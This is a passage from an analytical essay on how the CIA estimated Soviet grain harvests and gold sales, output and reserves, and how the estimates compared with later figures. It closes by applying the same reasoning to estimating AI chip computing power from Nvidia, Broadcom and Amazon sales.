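| 1985 | 200 (October 1985) | 190 (October 1985) | 191.7 |

David concludes that the CIA, using UPSTREET, made accurate estimates in every one of these years, and gives 1981 as an example. The match for 1981 is very close, but it is not evidence for the model, because the figure was leaked. The CIA explained in a footnote to its tables that the 1981 total "was unofficially reported at 158 million tons", and it did not count that figure among its own estimates.

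USDA's estimates for 1981 show how accurate the method was without a leak. USDA started at 210 million tons in May, when the winter grain looked healthy and the soil was moist. Drought followed, and USDA cut its estimate to 200 million in July, 185 million in August, 180 million in September and 175 million in October, when the harvest was almost complete. The last figure was still almost 17 million tons too high, an error of 11 percent.

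USDA's estimate was too high because it overestimated the yield by 13 percent. Dividing each total by its area gives about 1.43 tons per hectare for USDA's estimate and 1.26 for the official harvest. Soviet statisticians later reported that farms had harvested about 3 million more hectares than USDA had assumed, so its error in the area partly offset its error in the yield.

Information from inside the Soviet Union then led USDA to lower its estimate, which weather data and satellites had not done. In late March 1982 USDA learned that unofficial Soviet sources put the crop 10 to 15 million tons below its estimate. By May 1983 USDA had its figure at 160 million tons.

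When Moscow's annual report on the economic plan left out the harvest, USDA took the omission as confirmation that the crop was very poor, though it could not tell how poor. Such omissions soon stopped being a useful sign, because Moscow also withheld the totals for the much better harvests of 1982 and 1983.

Without 1981, the CIA's record covers four harvests. Its estimates for them were off by an average of 6.3 million tons, or 3.4 percent, using its October 1984 figure for the 1984 crop. That is within the range of UPSTREET's test errors and, by coincidence, the same average as in the 1950s. The satellites may have helped, but these two small samples don't show an improvement.

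An analyst who repeated the CIA's estimate from the year before would have been off by almost 19 million tons on average, three times the actual error of 6.3 million. But the four official harvests differed by less than 20 million tons, and a constant guess of 180 million would have been off by only 9.5 million. Nobody had a reason to pick that number in advance, though, since harvests had averaged 205 million tons in the late 1970s.

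The figures for 1982 and 1983 are also easier tests than they seem, because the CIA listed them in October 1984, a year or two after those harvests, when analysts had had time to revise them. Only the estimates for 1984 and 1985 clearly date from the end of the season, and both were more than 4 percent too high. In October 1984 the agency thought that even extremely bad conditions for the rest of the harvest would lower its estimate of 180 million tons by at most 5 million. The official figure was more than 7 million tons below that estimate, so the yields the agency had already assumed were probably too high.

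USDA came closer in both years, with errors of less than 2 percent. Its 1984 figure dates from June 1985, but in October 1985 the CIA still put the 1984 harvest at about 180 million tons. The two agencies' estimates were not independent, because the agencies exchanged information. Six Agriculture officials were on the distribution list for the CIA's October 1984 memorandum.

The CIA's estimates of the total harvest also look more accurate than its estimates for individual regions and crops, because some of the errors cancelled out. For 1985 its estimates for Russia, Ukraine and the smaller republics were too high by 10.5 million tons altogether, while its estimate for Kazakhstan was 3.2 million too low. It put that year's crop of wheat, the most important grain for bread, at 88 million tons, 13 percent above the official figure of 78.1 million. In 1982 it had overestimated wheat by almost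 6 million tons and underestimated coarse grains, such as barley and corn, by almost 12 million.

For 1985, the official figure of 191.7 million tons fell just inside the CIA's 90 percent range of 190 to 210 million, but below its 75 percent range, which began at 195 million. For 1986, the CIA estimated 195 million tons and gave a 98 percent probability that the crop would be between 180 and 210 million. Yegor Ligachev, a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had already announced a preliminary figure of roughly 210 million, at the top of that range. The CIA kept its estimate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet grain crop up, US exports down* (1986) reported that USDA raised its own by 15 million tons to match Ligachev's figure. The department described its new figure as independent confirmation, but after such a large revision it is hard to treat the match as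 a test of American methods.

Some estimates from the 1970s were much worse. On September 4, 1975, the CIA estimated that year's crop at 170 million tons, a figure it had just raised from 165 million, according to its *USSR* (1975). The official report that winter gave only 137 million, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet harvest failure*, a news story from Moscow. The CIA's estimate was 33 million tons, or 24 percent, too high, although Landsat was already in use.

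In the large misses of 1975, 1977 and 1981, analysts expected more grain than Moscow eventually reported. Part of the reason may be that the 1975 and 1981 crops were disasters, and an equation fitted to ordinary years is based on few such cases.

### Grain, or the official figure for grain?

The official figures are themselves suspect, and the American estimates of the 1980s matched them in bunker weight, not usable grain. The CIA used bunker weight in its harvest tables for 1984, 1985 and 1986, and advised readers to subtract an average of 11 percent before comparing Soviet harvests with American ones. That deduction reduces the official 1985 figure of 191.7 million tons to about 171 million tons of usable grain.

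Twenty years earlier the CIA had estimated usable grain directly, and its figures were far below the official ones. The next table subtracts 11 percent from the official harvests for 1958 to 1963 to show how much of the gap bunker weight can explain. The official figures and the CIA's estimates, in millions of tons, come from the CIA's 1965 report on Soviet grain statistics.

| Harvest | Official figure | Official figure less 11% | CIA estimate |
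|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 141 | 125 | 125 |
| 1959 | 126 | 112 | 100 |
| 1960 | 134 | 119 | 100 |
| 1961 | 138 | 123 | 115 |
| 1962 | 148 | 132 | 115 |
| 1963 | 111 | 99 | 95 |

Bunker weight accounts for the whole gap in 1958 but less than half of it in 1960. David gives a lower CIA estimate for 1963, 92 million tons, which would leave a larger gap in that year too. The CIA concluded that falsification might make up as much as 10 percent of the official claims.

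There was good evidence that officials were cheating. After a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee in January 1961, reports of false statistics emerged from all parts of the country. But the CIA estimated the amount of cheating as a residual, by subtracting its own harvest estimate and an allowance for bunker weight from the official total. If the CIA had underestimated the 1960 harvest by 10 million tons, it would have overestimated the cheating by the same amount.

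By the 1980s the large gap had disappeared, possibly because Soviet officials had become more honest. Another possible reason is that American analysts had switched to bunker weight and fitted their equations to official yields, which would close the gap even if the cheating continued.

To see why, suppose that officials exaggerate every harvest by the same proportion, so that the reported yield is k times the true yield. If the true yield is a + b × rainfall, then:

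reported yield = k × a + k × b × rainfall

An analyst who fits an equation to the reported yields gets k × a and k × b in place of a and b, and the equation fits just as well. With k = 1.1, it will overstate the real harvest by 10 percent, but comparing its prediction with next year's official figure won't reveal the mistake because the two will agree.

UPSTREET's equations were probably fitted to official Soviet yield data. The surviving reports do not explain how the fitting was done, but it would have required many years of past yields for each region, and the Soviet government was the main source of those. The CIA noted in 1965 that the "vast amount" of regional yield data Moscow had published since 1958 was of some use in its estimates.

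In satellite images, a bright red field is healthier than a pale one, and thick straw means more grain than thin straw, but analysts need a conversion ratio to turn these differences into tons. To get one, they have to compare images with harvests that someone has weighed. The CIA could do this for fields in the United States, but for Soviet fields it depended largely on Soviet figures.

The agreement in the 1980s is therefore good evidence that American analysts could predict roughly what Soviet statisticians would report. It also suggests that the amount of exaggeration was fairly stable, because a sudden change would have made the two sets of figures diverge, as happened after 1958. The estimates were more reliable on whether a harvest was better or worse than the last one than on its absolute size, because satellites could detect a drought in Kazakhstan whatever local officials reported.

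Even without any cheating, the size of the usable harvest was uncertain. Estimates of the difference between bunker weight and clean grain run from 8 to 15 percent, and the difference must have been larger after a wet harvest than after a dry one. For 1985, the official figure therefore implies between 163 and 176 million tons of usable grain. That 13-million-ton range is larger than the CIA's error in estimating that year's official total.

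The CIA's success with crops could not settle a much bigger dispute over its estimates of the whole Soviet economy. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, argued that the agency had greatly exaggerated the economy's size and growth and had failed to see how close it was to collapse. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later defended the analysts, arguing that they had recognized the slowdown and how serious it was long before the end. The CIA (1986) reported that growth in 1981–85 was heading for the worst result of any five-year plan since the Second World War, and that Moscow could no longer grow by continually adding workers and capital. This supports Trachtenberg on growth but doesn't answer Moynihan's charge about size. A ton of Soviet wheat was much the same as a ton of American wheat, but to estimate the size of the economy, analysts had to decide what a Soviet tractor,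 apartment or missile was worth in dollars.

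## What gold sales showed, and why the gold reserve was misjudged

Gold has a world price, so analysts did not have to argue about what Soviet gold was worth. Outsiders wanted to know how much gold Moscow sold, mined and held, but they could observe only the sales. The CIA eventually counted the sales almost exactly. Its estimates of output were sometimes fairly close and sometimes about double the real figure. Its estimate of the reserve was about ten times the figure a Soviet official announced in 1991.

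### Counting the sales

Soviet gold reached the West fairly openly. Time's *That Russian Gold* describes Aeroflot airliners landing in London and Paris with gold bars, marked with a hammer and sickle, to pay for wheat and other imports. By 1972 planes were taking the gold to Zurich instead, according to the CIA's *The World Gold Market in 1972 and Prospects for 1973* (1973). The agency's analysts worked from weekly reports of these sales.

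Russian sources later largely confirmed the CIA's estimates of Soviet gold sales. The CIA's *Financing Soviet Imports from the Developed West* (1973) puts sales at 465 tons in 1963, 462 in 1964 and 435 in 1965, for a total of 1,362 tons and average revenue of $511 million a year. Grebenyuk (2019), in *The Gold Factor and Soviet Gold Industry during the Stalin Epoch*, cites a Russian figure of 1,339.6 tons for the same three years, which makes the CIA's total less than 2 percent too high.

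The CIA's first estimate of Soviet gold sales in 1965 was too low. Its April 1966 briefing, *The Soviet Balance of Payments in Hard Currencies*, put them at only $310 million. The CIA's *Soviet Indebtedness to the West* (1970) raised the figure to $490 million by including a reported $180 million in gold that Italian banks had bought. At the official price of $35 an ounce, that was about 160 tons, more than a third of the year's total. Some of it was East European gold, which may be why the CIA's total ended up slightly too high.

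### Did gold sales mean a bad harvest?

The Soviet Union sold record amounts of gold while it was buying wheat after the crop failure of 1963. The table below gives figures from the CIA's 1970 report, in millions of dollars, to help check whether a jump in gold sales is a good indicator of a bad harvest.

| Year | Wheat imports | Gold sales | Hard-currency trade deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 12 | 303 | 50 |
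| 1960 | 0 | 149 | 278 |
| 1961 | 31 | 310 | 193 |
| 1962 | 0 | 239 | 267 |
| 1963 | 187 | 523 | 310 |
| 1964 | 570 | 520 | 533 |
| 1965 | 409 | 490 | 215 |
| 1966 | 495 | 45 | 266 |
| 1967 | 147 | 10 | Surplus of 84 |
| 1968 | 110 | 10 | 108 |
| 1969 | 10 | Negligible | 313 |

The correlation between wheat imports and gold sales in these years is only about 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. From 1959 to 1962 Moscow sold $1 billion of gold and bought almost no wheat. In 1966 it bought nearly $500 million of wheat and sold very little gold. An analyst who took gold sales as a sign of crop failure would have raised several false alarms and then missed the wheat imports of 1966.

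Even from 1963 to 1965, grain purchases explain only part of the gold sales. Grebenyuk reports that at least 707.5 tons of the gold, or 53 percent of the total, went to buy food. The rest could have gone to machinery, debts or anything else that required hard currency.

Gold sales collapsed after 1965 mainly because Moscow could borrow instead. Until 1964 it could not get Western loans for longer than five years. Then Britain broke with a limit agreed among Western export insurers and offered loans of up to 15 years, and France and Italy soon made similar offers. The CIA put Soviet medium- and long-term debt at about $380 million at the end of 1965 and more than $2 billion six years later. Most of the loans paid for machinery, but this left Moscow more of its export earnings to spend on wheat.

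Two years with almost the same trade deficit show the effect on gold. In 1964 the deficit was $533 million and Moscow sold $520 million in gold. In 1970 the deficit was $516 million, but Moscow sold only $4 million in gold, according to the CIA.

Moscow could also pay for wheat by cutting other imports. Its orders for Western factories and equipment fell from $554 million in 1963 to $264 million in 1965.

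### The sales of 1972 and 1956

The harvest failed again in 1972, and that year the Soviet Union sold large amounts of gold for the first time since 1965. The CIA's quarterly sales figures of 31, 61, 65 and 25 tons add up to 182 tons, but about 30 tons of that came from other Communist countries, mostly East Germany. Soviet sales were about 150 tons, worth $250 million to $300 million.

Soviet selling began in March at about a ton a day, before the summer drought and the large American grain contracts, and half of the 182 tons had reached the market by the end of June. The CIA thought Moscow was probably raising money in advance for grain. That is possible, because the January cold had already damaged the winter crop. But the price of gold was also rising, from $44 an ounce at the start of the year to a record $70 in August, which was a good reason to sell regardless of the weather. Sales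 fell sharply in the last quarter, when most of the grain had yet to arrive.

American government credit covered about 30 percent of Soviet grain imports in 1972–73. For 1973, the CIA expected a record Soviet trade deficit of $1.8 billion but gold sales of only about $400 million. It also estimated that the gold reserve had grown by 80 tons during 1972, despite the grain crisis, because the mines had produced more than the Soviet Union sold.

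The heavy Soviet gold sales of late 1956 had a political cause. The official harvest that year was much larger than the CIA had expected. In early October T. T. Ivanov, the official in charge of gold sales, announced that there would be no more in 1956. But after the Hungarian uprising broke out, Moscow sold heavily in November and December. The CIA estimated that it sold another $180 million in the first four months of 1957, more than in all of 1956. Ivanov said in London that Moscow needed currency to meet the debts of its Eastern European allies. Hungary alone owed Western creditors at least $140 million.

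Some of the gold Moscow sold before the war had not come from Soviet mines. In 1937 and 1938 it exported gold to Britain although it already had a large trade surplus with Britain. The CIA's preferred explanation was that the Spanish Republic was spending the gold it had sent to Moscow for safekeeping during the civil war. Grebenyuk puts that deposit at 510 tons, equal to several years of Soviet mine output.

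Falling oil income also led Moscow to sell gold. In 1990 it sold 470 tons to make up the shortfall and to pay for goods it had already ordered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Sold Off Two-Thirds of Gold Reserves*. A large sale was therefore fairly good evidence that Moscow wanted hard currency it could not earn or borrow on acceptable terms, but analysts needed other information to find out why.

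### Early estimates of output

The percentage changes the government published before the war implied output of 5 to 6 million ounces (about 155 to 185 tons) a year in the late 1930s. But in March 1937 A. P. Serebrovsky, the head of Glavzoloto, claimed that the country had produced more than 10.6 million ounces (about 330 tons) in 1936.

By 1957 the CIA knew that the percentages left out Dalstroy, the forced-labor organization in Siberia, and thought this omission explained most of the difference. It estimated Dalstroy's output at about 5 million ounces a year and total output at around 10 million ounces, or 311 tons, in each year from 1936 to 1940. The Dalstroy figure was close to a residual estimate, so any exaggeration by Serebrovsky would have inflated it.

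Dalstroy mined 33 tons in 1936 and peaked at 80 tons in 1940, according to Grebenyuk's archival figures. Dalstroy and Glavzoloto together averaged 135 tons a year from 1936 to 1940. Another archival series, which may include old coins and scrap, averages 160 tons. The CIA was right that the older estimates left out a major producer, but those estimates were still much closer to the truth than the CIA's own figure.

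The CIA also overestimated output in the 1950s. Its *Current Status of Research on Soviet Gold Production* (1958) put 1957 production at about 5.3 million ounces, or 165 tons. New data on Soviet production plans had seemed to confirm the analysts' earlier, less direct estimates, which gave them false confidence. The table in Flynn's later study gives only 94 tons for 1957. Russian figures that Grebenyuk cites imply an average of 118 tons a year for 1951 to 1960, so the 1958 estimate was probably much too high and the later one perhaps somewhat low.

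The CIA had resisted an even higher estimate, whose origin the censors have removed. Until the autumn of 1956, that estimate was about three times the agency's own. The memorandum also warns against inferring mine output from the number of gold bars that Soviet refineries produced, because the refineries must also have melted down the Spanish gold.

The CIA based its revised figures mainly on output from the Northeast, the largest gold region. Soviet publications showed that the region accounted for 60 to 65 percent of mined gold in the late 1950s. The CIA estimated that the region had mined 48 tons in 1957, which at a 60 percent share meant 80 tons for the whole country. It then added 14 tons that refineries recovered from copper ore, at an average of 35 grams per ton of refined copper, for a total of 94 tons.

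This method worked only while the Northeast's share stayed roughly constant. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building the huge Muruntau plant, thousands of kilometers away in Uzbekistan. The old method would have missed any gold produced there.

### How much gold could Muruntau produce?

The CIA's first estimate of Muruntau's output, 20 tons a year, was a guess by analogy. In 1966 the magazine *Soviet Life* had suggested that the deposit might be about as big as Kalgoorlie in Australia, which produced about that much. Photographs from 1971 to 1973 showed a plant far too large for that output.

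A CIA analyst got the idea for a better method from a television interview. After Hurricane Agnes damaged a sewage works in the United States, one of its engineers told reporters that the size of the tanks determined how much sewage the plant could process. The analyst remembered the round tanks at Muruntau, in which finely ground ore settled out of water to form a thick pulp. The plant extracted the gold from this pulp. The larger the surface of the tanks, the more ore could settle each day.

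Flynn describes the calculation that followed. Written as one equation, it is:

gold per year = (tank area ÷ area needed per daily ton of ore) × days × share of capacity in use × gold per ton of ore × share recovered

The figures went in as follows:

1. The finished plant would have 18 tanks, each 165 feet across, with a total surface of about 384,900 square feet.
2. At four square feet for each daily ton of ore, the plant could process about 96,200 tons a day.
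3. At 95 percent of capacity for 360 days, that came to 32.9 million tons of ore a year.
4. At 0.15 troy ounces of gold per ton, the ore contained about 4.94 million ounces.
5. A plant that recovered 92 percent of it would produce 4.54 million ounces, or about 141 tons.

The American engineers the CIA consulted thought the plant might need as much as five square feet per ton, which would reduce the result to 113 tons. With four square feet per ton and 97 percent recovery, the result would be 149 tons. The CIA took 113 to 149 tons as its range.

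The agency then checked the result against another part of the plant, the tall mixers where chemicals drew gold from the pulp after it left the settling tanks. Analysts used a ground-level photograph in the Soviet magazine *Sputnik* to estimate each mixer's volume at 22,500 cubic feet. The plant would have 84 mixers, and each daily ton of ore needed about 20 cubic feet, so the mixers could handle 94,500 tons a day. That implied 138.7 tons of gold a year. The agency settled on 135 tons, almost seven times its first guess and about 25 times what other intelligence services had estimated.

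The mixers were a good check on how much ore the plant could process, but not on how much gold the ore contained, because both calculations used the same 0.15 ounces per ton. If the ore had held half as much gold, both estimates would have been double the true figure and would still have agreed.

The CIA had evidence for its figure. An American geologist who read Russian had compared Muruntau with similar deposits elsewhere, and Soviet tests of new quartz deposits had found 0.15 to 0.57 ounces of gold per ton. The analysts were almost certain that the tests included Muruntau, but they had no measurement of the ore actually going through the plant. They treated 0.15 as a minimum, and some experts thought 0.20 was more likely, a grade that would have raised the estimate to between 151 and 199 tons.

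They also had a tip from a Soviet monetary specialist, who told a former economic adviser to the American president that Muruntau would produce at least as much as the Magadan region. The CIA estimated that Magadan was producing about 85 tons a year. The tip was evidence that the first guess of 20 tons was too low, but it was consistent with both 85 tons and 135.

Muruntau produced 53 tons of gold in 2001 and 61 tons in 2014, less than half of the CIA's estimate. The CIA seems to have overestimated how much gold each ton of ore would yield, rather than the amount of ore. NS Energy reports that the mine more recently produced 38.5 million tons of ore a year, somewhat more than the 26 to 33 million tons implied by the tank calculation. Dividing the 2014 gold output by that ore figure gives about 1.6 grams of gold per ton, while the CIA had expected the plant to recover about 4.3 grams.

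This rough comparison doesn't prove that the plant produced only 60 tons a year in the late 1970s. The mine has expanded since then, and its ore may have changed. A higher gold price also makes poorer ore worth processing, as the CIA had observed in South Africa. Still, the most likely weak point is the ore grade, the one important number the agency could not get from photographs.

The estimate for the whole country also looks too high. Flynn's table has Soviet output rising from 192 tons in 1969 to 326 tons in 1975, including 90 tons from Muruntau. But in 1991 Grigory Khanin, a Soviet economist, put production at 180 to 200 tons a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Gold Reserves Fall Far Below Estimates*. The Los Angeles Times describes the 470 tons sold in 1990 as roughly twice annual production, which implies about 235 tons a year. Output might have fallen since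 1975, but a drop of 90 tons or more would have been very large.

### Adding up the reserve

Since the CIA could not see the reserve, it calculated it as a running sum:

reserve at the end of the year = reserve at the start + output − domestic use − sales

For 1963, for example, the CIA started with $2,140 million in gold. It added $153 million for output, then subtracted $523 million for sales and $30 million for jewelry, dentistry and industry. This left $1,740 million, or about 1,550 tons. In some years it also adjusted for gold from China and North Korea or for loans to Eastern Europe.

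As with the grain stockpile, errors build up from year to year. If analysts overestimate output by 80 tons every year, after 25 years their estimate of the reserve will be 80 × 25 = 2,000 tons too high.

Errors that vary randomly from year to year matter much less, because many of them cancel out. If each year's estimate is typically off by 80 tons, is as likely to be too low as too high, and has an error independent of other years' errors, the typical error in the 25-year total is 80 × √25 = 400 tons. But the errors in gold output were unlikely to be independent, because an analyst who assumes the wrong ore grade for Muruntau one year will probably assume it the next year too.

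A moderate error in estimated output can also cause a much larger percentage error in the estimated reserve. A country that starts with 600 tons of gold, mines 200 tons a year, and sells or uses 210 tons a year will have 350 tons left after 25 years. An analyst who has every other figure right but estimates output at 280 tons a year will calculate a reserve of 2,350 tons. An output estimate that is 40 percent too high therefore produces a reserve estimate almost seven times the true figure.

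The CIA gave a 20 percent range of error for its reserve estimates. That meant plus or minus about $610 million at the end of 1955, but only about $200 million at the end of 1965, because the estimated reserve was smaller. Selling gold does not reduce an earlier error in the estimate, so if the agency might have been wrong by $610 million in 1955, it might have been wrong by at least that much in 1965 unless it had learned something new about the stock itself.

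### Checking the running sum

Soviet figures that have since come out show that the CIA was already overestimating the reserve in the 1950s. In 1957 the CIA put it at about $4 billion, or roughly 3,550 tons. According to Grebenyuk, most researchers accept 2,049 tons for 1953, which is about 1,500 tons less. The CIA overestimated output in 1936–40 by a total of 750 to 880 tons, which could account for about half of that gap.

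By 1970 the agency had lowered its estimates of the reserve to about 2,700 tons at the end of 1955 and about 1,200 at the end of 1964. Grebenyuk cites a figure of 577 tons "by 1965". If that means the start of the year, the CIA's estimate was about twice as high. If it means the end of the year, the CIA's estimate was 895 tons, which is 55 percent too high. In both cases the Soviet figure lies outside the agency's 20 percent range.

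The CIA's estimates and the Soviet figures agree much better on how much the gold reserve fell than on how large it was. The CIA's estimate fell by about 1,500 tons from the end of 1955 to the end of 1964, while the Soviet figures fell by 1,472 tons between 1953 and a date given as "by 1965". Part of this agreement could be luck, because the dates do not line up exactly and the Soviet Union may have sold as much as 311 tons in the winter of 1953–54. But the agreement suggests that the CIA was tracking the flows reasonably well in those years and had started with too high an estimate of the reserve.

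### The 240 tons

In September 1991 Grigory Yavlinsky, who was in charge of Soviet economic reform, announced that the country had only 240 tons of gold left, worth about $2.7 billion. The Christian Science Monitor called this one-tenth of the CIA's estimate, which implies an estimate of about 2,400 tons. Other Western estimates had been just as far off. Time's *Desperately Seeking Rubles* reported that they ranged from 2,500 to 3,500 tons when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms began in the mid-1980s.

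A few months before the announcement, the Soviet State Bank reported that it held 374 tons at the end of June, a strong hint that these estimates were wrong. Many Western economists assumed that Moscow was hiding more gold elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times. They had some reason to, because in the late 1930s, as Grebenyuk describes, the government had moved some of the gold from the State Bank to the finance commissariat and the secret police, so the bank's accounts no longer showed the whole reserve. But in assuming this, the economists trusted a running sum more than a direct report of the stock.

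Soviet officials then gave different accounts of where the gold had gone. Yavlinsky said the government had sold 470 tons in 1990 and pawned another 110 tons in 1991, with little prospect of getting it back. Nikolai Ryzhkov, a former prime minister, said the reserve had been 784 tons in January 1990. Khanin counted 135 tons of sales between January and October 1991. The Los Angeles Times reported 134 tons in the last three months alone, which is exactly the State Bank's June figure minus Yavlinsky's 240. That subtraction leaves out any gold the mines delivered in those months.

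These figures can be put through the same equation as the reserve estimates:

- Ryzhkov's 784 tons is the starting point.
- Output of 190 to 235 tons a year adds between 330 and 410 tons over the 21 months to September 1991.
- The sales and the pawned gold take away 715 tons.
- Domestic use takes away perhaps 70 tons, at the rate that the CIA had estimated for 1970.

The result is about 330 to 410 tons, 90 to 170 tons more than Yavlinsky announced. Errors in the figures may explain part of the difference, and so may theft, since Khanin said the small, partly private mining teams stole much of what they dug.

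After the failed coup of August 1991, officials said that some gold was missing. Many Russians suspected the Communist Party, and Time wrote that the party appeared to have taken it. Party officials denied taking any money, and several investigations recovered little. On September 26 the Soviet news agency Tass reported that members of the coup committee had secretly ordered the transfer of "ten percent of the Soviet gold reserve, worth $4 billion" to the West. If $4 billion was the value of the gold they moved, that gold would have weighed about 350 tons, more than the entire reserve that Yavlinsky announced.

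Even if all these suspicions were correct, theft in 1990 and 1991 could not explain the large Western overestimate, because if Ryzhkov was right, most of the supposed gold was already missing in January 1990. That autumn, many Western analysts still believed the country had 1,500 to 2,000 tons.

### Output, sales or deception?

The best explanation is that the CIA overestimated output for many years. It estimated Soviet production at 326 tons in 1975, while the figures from 1990 and 1991 point to between 180 and 235 tons a year. If real output stayed in that range from 1975 to 1990 and the agency kept using 326 tons, the error would have added up to between 1,450 and 2,350 tons. The gap in 1991, about 2,160 tons, falls within that range. Muruntau alone could account for about half of the gap. If the plant produced around 60 tons a year from 1977 to 1990 and the CIA counted 135, the difference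 adds up to 1,050 tons.

This calculation is uncertain because the CIA may have changed its output estimates after 1975, and Soviet mines may have produced more in the 1970s than in 1990. But the agency had already overestimated output for the 1930s and again for the 1950s, so another long overestimate would not be surprising.

Undetected sales probably made the gap larger. Yavlinsky's figures indicated that for about five years Moscow had been selling more gold than it mined, in some years as much as 500 tons, and the Los Angeles Times said the sales exceeded most Western estimates. Khanin, however, said the sales were easy to detect because the Swiss market recorded them. The Italian purchases of 1965 show that a large transaction could be missed in the first count. Pawned gold might be even harder to track, because it leaves the owner's control without appearing as a sale.

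Unseen sales can explain only part of the gap between Western estimates of the reserve and Ryzhkov's figure of 784 tons. If Moscow had sold 500 tons a year from 1986 to 1989, which is almost certainly too much, the reserve would have shrunk by 305 to 350 tons a year, given output of 190 to 235 tons and domestic use of 40. Adding those losses to Ryzhkov's figure gives a reserve of between 2,000 and 2,200 tons at the end of 1985. That is still below the lowest Western estimate that Time gives for the start of the reforms, so if Ryzhkov's figure is right, those estimates must have been too high before the heavy selling began.

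The Soviet government also deceived the West about its gold. Valentin Pavlov, the last Soviet prime minister, confirmed in a February 1993 interview that it had done so systematically, according to The Independent's *Fool's gold* (1993). He said that ministers had attracted foreign loans by convincing Western firms that they were lending to a rich country. Soviet officials had told Anders Aslund, a Swedish specialist on the Soviet economy, that publishing the size of the reserve would damage their credit, which fits Pavlov's account.

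Pavlov's statement explains why nobody in Moscow corrected the Western estimates, but not how they became so high, since the CIA's running sum did not depend on Soviet claims about the reserve. False information about the mines could have affected that sum, as Serebrovsky's boast did, but the short news report of the interview mentions none. The government may have needed to do little more than stay silent for Western analysts to overestimate its wealth.

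Some people suspected the opposite deception, that the government had more gold than it admitted. According to Wilcox's *Gold Reserves and Monetary Power* (2021), writers in the newspaper *Moscow News* asked in November 1991 whether the low reserve figure showed real weakness or official dishonesty intended to raise the price of gold. A country that sells gold can gain if buyers think it has little left, and a country that wants more time to pay its debts has a reason to look poor. But a government with a large secret hoard would have had little reason to pawn 110 tons. The State Bank's figure of 374 tons and Ryzhkov's of 784 also fit a reserve that was shrinking fast.

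Soviet economists, like Western lenders, had believed in the larger reserve. They had no access to the official statistics either, and had assumed that the Western estimates were correct.

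## Estimating compute from chip sales and imports

The Soviet government hid its gold output, but most companies that sell AI chips are publicly traded and must report their revenue every quarter. Outsiders can therefore estimate fairly well how much AI computing power the world has. Finding out who uses it is much harder, especially in China, where some of the chips arrived illegally.

### From revenue to chips

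Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports how much money it makes from them but usually not how many it sells. Epoch AI calculates the number from the revenue, one chip model at a time:

computing power sold = revenue from the model ÷ price per chip × H100-equivalents per chip

Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The company doesn't consistently break this down by model, but its executives give investors hints, such as that the new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70 percent of computing revenue in the spring of 2025. Prices are less certain. In March 2024, analysts' estimates of the price of an H100 chip ranged from $25,000 to $40,000.

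Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that Nvidia earned $40 billion in one quarter, 70 percent of it from Blackwell chips at $35,000 each and the rest from H100s at $25,000. It would have sold 800,000 Blackwells and 480,000 H100s. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the total is 2.48 million H100-equivalents. The total would be about 5 percent lower if Blackwells made up 60 percent of revenue, or 10 percent lower if they sold for $40,000 each.

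The conversion to H100-equivalents compares chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, a compact format in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Peak speed does not reflect a chip's memory or software, and Epoch AI warns that an H100-equivalent may be more useful on one type of chip than on another. The conversion works best for training, which depends mostly on calculating speed.

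Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through another chip company, Broadcom. Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. Roughly 65 percent came from custom chips, mostly for Google, so Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs. To estimate the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of a chip's parts and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60 percent of the price as gross profit. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would then sell for 5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500.

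For the TPU v7, which Google released in late 2025, this method gives a price of about $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50 percent more chips.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the price of these chips is as uncertain as that of the v7, their computing power could be between about 1.6 million and 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer models are faster.

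Analysts can also check these totals against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that they can work out how much memory and other parts a given number of chips would use, then compare that with industry estimates of how much suppliers made.

### How well the counts match disclosed sales

Analysts rarely get to check their estimates against Nvidia's own sales figures. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too low. Its figure for total computing power was about 7 percent too low.

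The match for Hopper is only limited evidence that the estimate is right, because Epoch AI had raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. American grain analysts probably had a similar problem with official Soviet yields. But the revenue figures came from Nvidia's accounts, so a huge error was unlikely.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's total sales at over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. A 7 percent error in the Nvidia figure would be about a million H100-equivalents.

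Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was much less accurate. In January 2026 it estimated that 2.5 million existed. A month later, Amazon said it had deployed just over 1.4 million. Amazon doesn't report quarterly revenue for the chip, so Epoch AI started from about a million chips that it believed were at two large sites built for Anthropic. It then had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. The CIA had used the same method to estimate Soviet gold output from one region's share. A model that Epoch AI built from the same kind of evidence gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is just inside the low end.

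### Who uses the chips

A chip can pass through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. For example, Nvidia designs the chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, Dell puts it in a server, Microsoft buys the server, and OpenAI rents it. Nvidia's sales figures don't show who rents the chip.

For any one developer, the chips have to balance, just as grain did:

compute used = chips the company owns + chips it rents − chips it rents out − chips it uses for other purposes − chips not yet running

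Chip sales are growing so fast that even a short delay between sale and use leaves a large share of all the chips ever sold not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of the year it needed only weeks, but the total delay can be longer because Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

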